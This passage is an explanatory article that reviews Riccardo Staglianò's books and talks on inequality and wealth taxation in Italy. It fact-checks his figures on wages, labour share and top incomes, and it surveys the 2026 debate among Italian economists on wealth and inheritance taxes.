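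The comparison was roughly right, since Facebook had about 2.9 billion monthly users. Zuckerberg also held a majority of the shareholders' votes, so the board could not easily overrule him. But the note's claim that Bezos and Musk had not paid a cent of tax in the past years is exaggerated. In 2021 the American newsroom ProPublica found that Bezos had paid no federal income tax in 2007 and 2011, and Musk none in 2018. Both men paid in other years, and Musk said he would owe more than $11 billion for 2021.

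Their tax bills were often low because the United States taxes the rise in a share's value only when the owner sells. A founder can become billions of dollars richer in a year and have almost no taxable income. This is the main reason for taxing such people on what they own, as Staglianò later proposed for Italy.

He usually presented the book as a monologue, with about twenty slides behind him. The third slide was about Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service, which he had supplied to Ukraine after the Russian invasion. Staglianò thought the decision was right in substance but not in method. He calls this his most prophetic slide and notes that American media raised the same alarm almost a year later. He has a good case, because in September 2023 Musk confirmed that he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, which meant one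 businessman had in effect vetoed a military operation.

### The wage chart

The second-to-last slide was about Italy. Staglianò told the audience that inequality in Italian cities had not yet produced anything as terrible as the centre of San Francisco. He then showed them how average wages had changed in 22 European countries from 1990 to 2020, using OECD data. Lithuania had the largest rise, 276% from a low base. Wages grew by 85% in Ireland, 33% in Germany, 31% in France and 30% in Greece. Italy was the only country where they fell, by 2.9%.

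Ending the comparison in 2020 makes Italy look slightly worse, because the pandemic put millions of Italians on reduced hours that year, which lowered average pay. Staglianò himself reports that Italy's figure rose above zero in 2021 and fell below it again in 2022. But Italy was still last in 2021, and no rise in thirty years would be almost as bad as a small fall.

He could not understand why politicians, especially on the left, had not printed the chart as big as a mural and set up study groups to work on it day and night. He also could not understand why workers, including an impoverished middle class, had not loudly demanded an explanation. Since nobody else took up the subject, he did. The title *Hanno vinto i ricchi* echoes the American investor Warren Buffett's remark that his own class, the rich, was winning the class war.

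Staglianò asked what caused the fall, who was most to blame, why the people it hurt did not rebel, and how to reverse it. He summarizes his explanation at the start of *Tassare i milionari*, writing that capital has waged total war on workers for forty years.

Weak productivity growth could also explain the wage chart. Output per hour has barely grown in Italy since the late 1990s, while it has grown a good deal in Germany and France. Firms can't keep raising pay for long if their workers produce no more than before, even if the owners take no larger share. The chart alone therefore can't show that the rich won, because that would also require a fall in labour's share of what the country produces.

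He supports a minimum wage, which Italy does not have, as one remedy. He calls the proposal very reasonable and criticises the governing majority for blocking it. He thinks that neither a minimum wage nor the *reddito di cittadinanza* ("citizens' income"), a benefit for poor households that the government has since abolished, would have dealt with the structural causes of low pay, but that both would have helped. He is right to limit the claim, because a minimum wage raises the lowest pay and the chart shows the average.

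### How much richer the rich have become

Einaudi has also released the opening of the next book's first chapter, *Sempre piú disuguali* ("More and More Unequal"). Staglianò begins with a ranking by the Swiss bank UBS showing that the wealth of Italy's billionaires grew by 10% in a year, twenty times the growth forecast for the economy. He says everyone knows the rich are getting richer, and asks by how much and why.

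His evidence on labour's share comes from an article in *Il Sole 24 Ore*, the business daily that Confindustria controls, which he likes to point out is not a communist newspaper. Riccardo Gallo, a professor at Rome's Sapienza University, reported there that labour's share of value added (the value of firms' output minus what they buy from other firms) fell by 12 points between 2020 and 2023, while the share that went to profits rose by 14%.

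These figures begin in a year when the pandemic had sharply reduced profits, which made labour's share unusually high. Labour's share of the whole economy moved by only a few points in the national accounts over this period, so Gallo was probably describing a group of larger companies. Staglianò also writes that managers took the gains, but managers' salaries count as labour income, while profits go to shareholders or stay in the firm.

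Staglianò also cites an Oxfam estimate that the working class lost about 15% between 2019 and 2023. According to the OECD, Italian real wages fell by about 7% from the end of 2019 to early 2024, still one of the largest falls among its members.

Staglianò relies on Valeria Cirillo, of the University of Bari, for figures on top incomes. The 10% of people with the highest incomes now receive 40% of national income, up from 28% in the 1980s. He restates this as a 43% rise in the inequality of real pay packets, but the 43% is the growth in the top 10%'s share of national income, which includes rents and profits as well as pay.

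He makes a similar slip when he writes that employees and pensioners pay over 80% of taxes. This is true of Irpef, the personal income tax, but not of total tax revenue, which also includes VAT and the tax on company profits.

Staglianò compares Giovanni Ferrero, whose family company makes Nutella, with Marcus Licinius Crassus, the richest man in ancient Rome. Ferrero is worth about 700,000 times today's average income, and Crassus was worth 526,000 times the average income of his own day. Both figures divide wealth built up over many years by one year's average income, so they don't show how much more either man earned than other people. If both fortunes returned 5% a year, Ferrero's yearly income would be about 35,000 times the average and Crassus's about 26,000 times.

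Guido Alfani, an economic historian at Bocconi University in Milan, gives Staglianò a better historical argument. Alfani told him that the share of wealth held by the richest 0.1% collapsed after the crash of 1929 but not after the crisis of 2007–2008, because this time nobody asked those who could afford it to contribute. Staglianò contrasts this with Cosimo de' Medici, whom Florence called back from exile to settle its debts after it lost a war. (He says the war was with Pisa, but it was with Lucca.)

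### The tax he proposes

Staglianò proposes a small tax on the wealth of the richest 0.1%, a group of about 50,000 adults. The economists Acciari, Alvaredo and Morelli estimated that members of this group owned an average of nearly €16 million each in 2016. A 1% rate, used here only as an example, would raise about €8 billion a year if nobody avoided the tax, and less if it applied only to wealth above a threshold.

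Italy already taxes many kinds of property. Valori.it's *Tax the rich?* (2026) quotes a count by CGIA di Mestre, a small-business association, which found that such taxes brought in €49.8 billion in 2022. The largest was the property tax IMU, at €22.7 billion, and the count even includes car tax and the television licence. What Italy lacks is a tax on a person's total wealth. Only three European countries still had a general one in 2025, and their revenue in 2023 varied widely:

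- Switzerland, where each canton sets its own tax, raised 1.16% of GDP;
- Norway, which charges about 1% on wealth above roughly €147,000, raised 0.61%;
- Spain, which charges 0.16% to 3.5% above €700,000, raised 0.21%.

Norway's example weakens the case for Staglianò's idea. The Norwegian tax does well partly because its low threshold brings in a large part of the middle class, which a tax on one person in a thousand would not do.

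### What economists were arguing in 2026

Italian economists debated a wealth tax throughout the first half of 2026. They were responding to politicians and to one another, not to Staglianò. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had promised that her government would never introduce one. The CGIL was in favour, and the centre-left was divided.

Granaglia (2026), in *Patrimoniale*, argued for a wealth tax on grounds of fairness. Article 53 of the Italian constitution requires people to contribute according to their ability to pay. If two people have the same income but one also owns a fortune, the wealthier one can borrow against it, draw on it in bad times and may grow richer without working, and so can afford to pay more. To the complaint that a wealth tax taxes the same money twice, she replies that it reaches an ability to pay that income tax misses.

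New research supports the premise that the rich pay too little. Dalle Luche, Guzzardi and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Regressivity at the Top of the Italian Tax System*, estimated that the richest tenth of Italians earn an average return of 5% on their wealth, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. They also found that the share of income paid in tax starts to fall within the top 7%. But their simulations are compatible with higher top rates on either income or wealth, so a government could accept their findings and raise only income tax at the top.

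In *Tassare i ricchi*, Liberati and Paradiso (2026) accept that an exceptional tax on wealth may be appropriate, but they would rather repair the ordinary tax system. They worry that politicians will use billionaires as a symbol while most revenue keeps coming from wages and taxes on spending. The warning is fair, though a government could introduce the exceptional tax and repair the ordinary system too.

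The sharpest disagreement was over how much a wealth tax would raise. Granaglia cites a proposal by Salvatore Morelli, one of the three economists behind the estimate of Italian fortunes, to tax net wealth between €2 million and €8 million at 2% and anything above that at 3%. If each rate applied only to its own band, somebody with €10 million would pay €180,000 a year. That would be 36% of the fortune's annual earnings at a 5% return, and 72% at a 2.5% return.

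Morelli expects the tax to raise between €16 billion and €21.5 billion a year, depending on how many people avoid it. This is 0.7% to 1% of Italy's GDP, more than Norway collects from a much larger part of its population. His rates are two to three times Norway's, which accounts for some of the difference, but high rates also give people more reason to hide their money or leave.

Leonardi and Rizzo (2026), in *Un fisco più equo*, doubt that a wealth tax would raise the money. They cite a study for the European Commission, which found that wealth taxes in Europe had raised little and were easy to escape. Nannicini (2026), in *Qual è la vera partita della tassazione*, cites the same study and adds that France drastically cut back its wealth tax after revenue had fallen from €5 billion to little more than €1 billion. He has the order wrong. The French tax was still raising more than €4 billion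 in 2017, and revenue fell because the government then replaced it with a tax on real estate alone.

Valuation is a more serious difficulty. Reichlin (2026), in *L'arma spuntata della patrimoniale e gli errori della sinistra sul Fisco*, points out that much Italian wealth is in family companies whose shares nobody trades, so there is no market price on which to base the tax. If the government exempted these companies, the tax could fall more lightly on the very rich than on the comfortably off. This problem affects Staglianò's best-known example, Ferrero, whose company is not listed.

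People may also move abroad. Valori.it cites a figure of some 12,000 people leaving France in 2016, but a French government advisory council considers the effect marginal. Granaglia would charge an exit tax and keep people liable for several years after they leave. Italy attracts rich foreigners with a flat annual charge on their foreign income, which the government set at €100,000 in 2017 and doubled in 2024. Staglianò calls the country a kind of tax haven for multimillionaires.

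### Inheritance and machines

Several of these economists want Italy to raise its inheritance tax, which is very low. A child pays nothing on the first €1 million from a parent and 4% on the rest. Leonardi and Rizzo report that inheritance and gift taxes raise 0.04% of GDP in Italy, 0.23% in Spain and 0.6% in France. They want to use the money from a higher tax to cut income tax for the middle class. Nannicini would bring the tax up to European standards, and Granaglia would start with inheritance tax while the argument over a general wealth tax continues. Staglianò is sympathetic too, and quotes Winston Churchill's view that taxing inheritances was a corrective against "a race of idle rich".

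Leonardi and Rizzo estimate the gain at about €7 billion, either from a 10% rate with the present exemptions or from a lower exemption of €700,000 and progressive rates like those in France. But by their own figures, the first option would raise less than €2.5 billion, because the tax now raises less than €1 billion, mostly at 4%. To reach €7 billion, the government would have to tax more people or charge much higher rates.

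Reichlin is doubtful even about inheritance tax. He cites research in which abolishing inherited wealth would lower the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, by less than 1% among taxpayers aged 60 to 64. He argues that parents' education and neighbourhood matter more, and that scholarships would do more for social mobility. This is a good objection to anyone who expects inheritance tax to equalise incomes, but a weaker one to Staglianò, who objects to the power of a very small group. The Gini index covers everybody, so it changes little when only a few people at the top gain or lose.

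Nannicini connects the dispute to Staglianò's older subject. Citing the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, he points out that welfare states depend almost entirely on taxing work and consumption. Artificial intelligence could reduce workers' share of the economy just when more people need help. Nannicini would first shift taxes towards consumption and the profits of digital monopolies, and give citizens a stake in AI companies through public investment funds. Taxes on robots and computing power would come later, if machines ever produce nearly everything. His proposal suggests when a government might need the robot tax that Staglianò had mentioned in *Lavoretti*.

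It is unclear what Staglianò himself has argued about generative AI in his articles for *Il Venerdì* since 2023.

### Trento

In 2026 the Trento economics festival included him in its series of meetings with authors. Festival dell'Economia's *Tax the millionaires. Take the rich to give to the poor* (2026) lists his talk at the city's Chamber of Commerce. The setting was less friendly than the title suggests, since the publisher of the business newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* has helped organise the festival since 2022. The Trento and Sarzana festivals' biographies of him list his books but no prizes.
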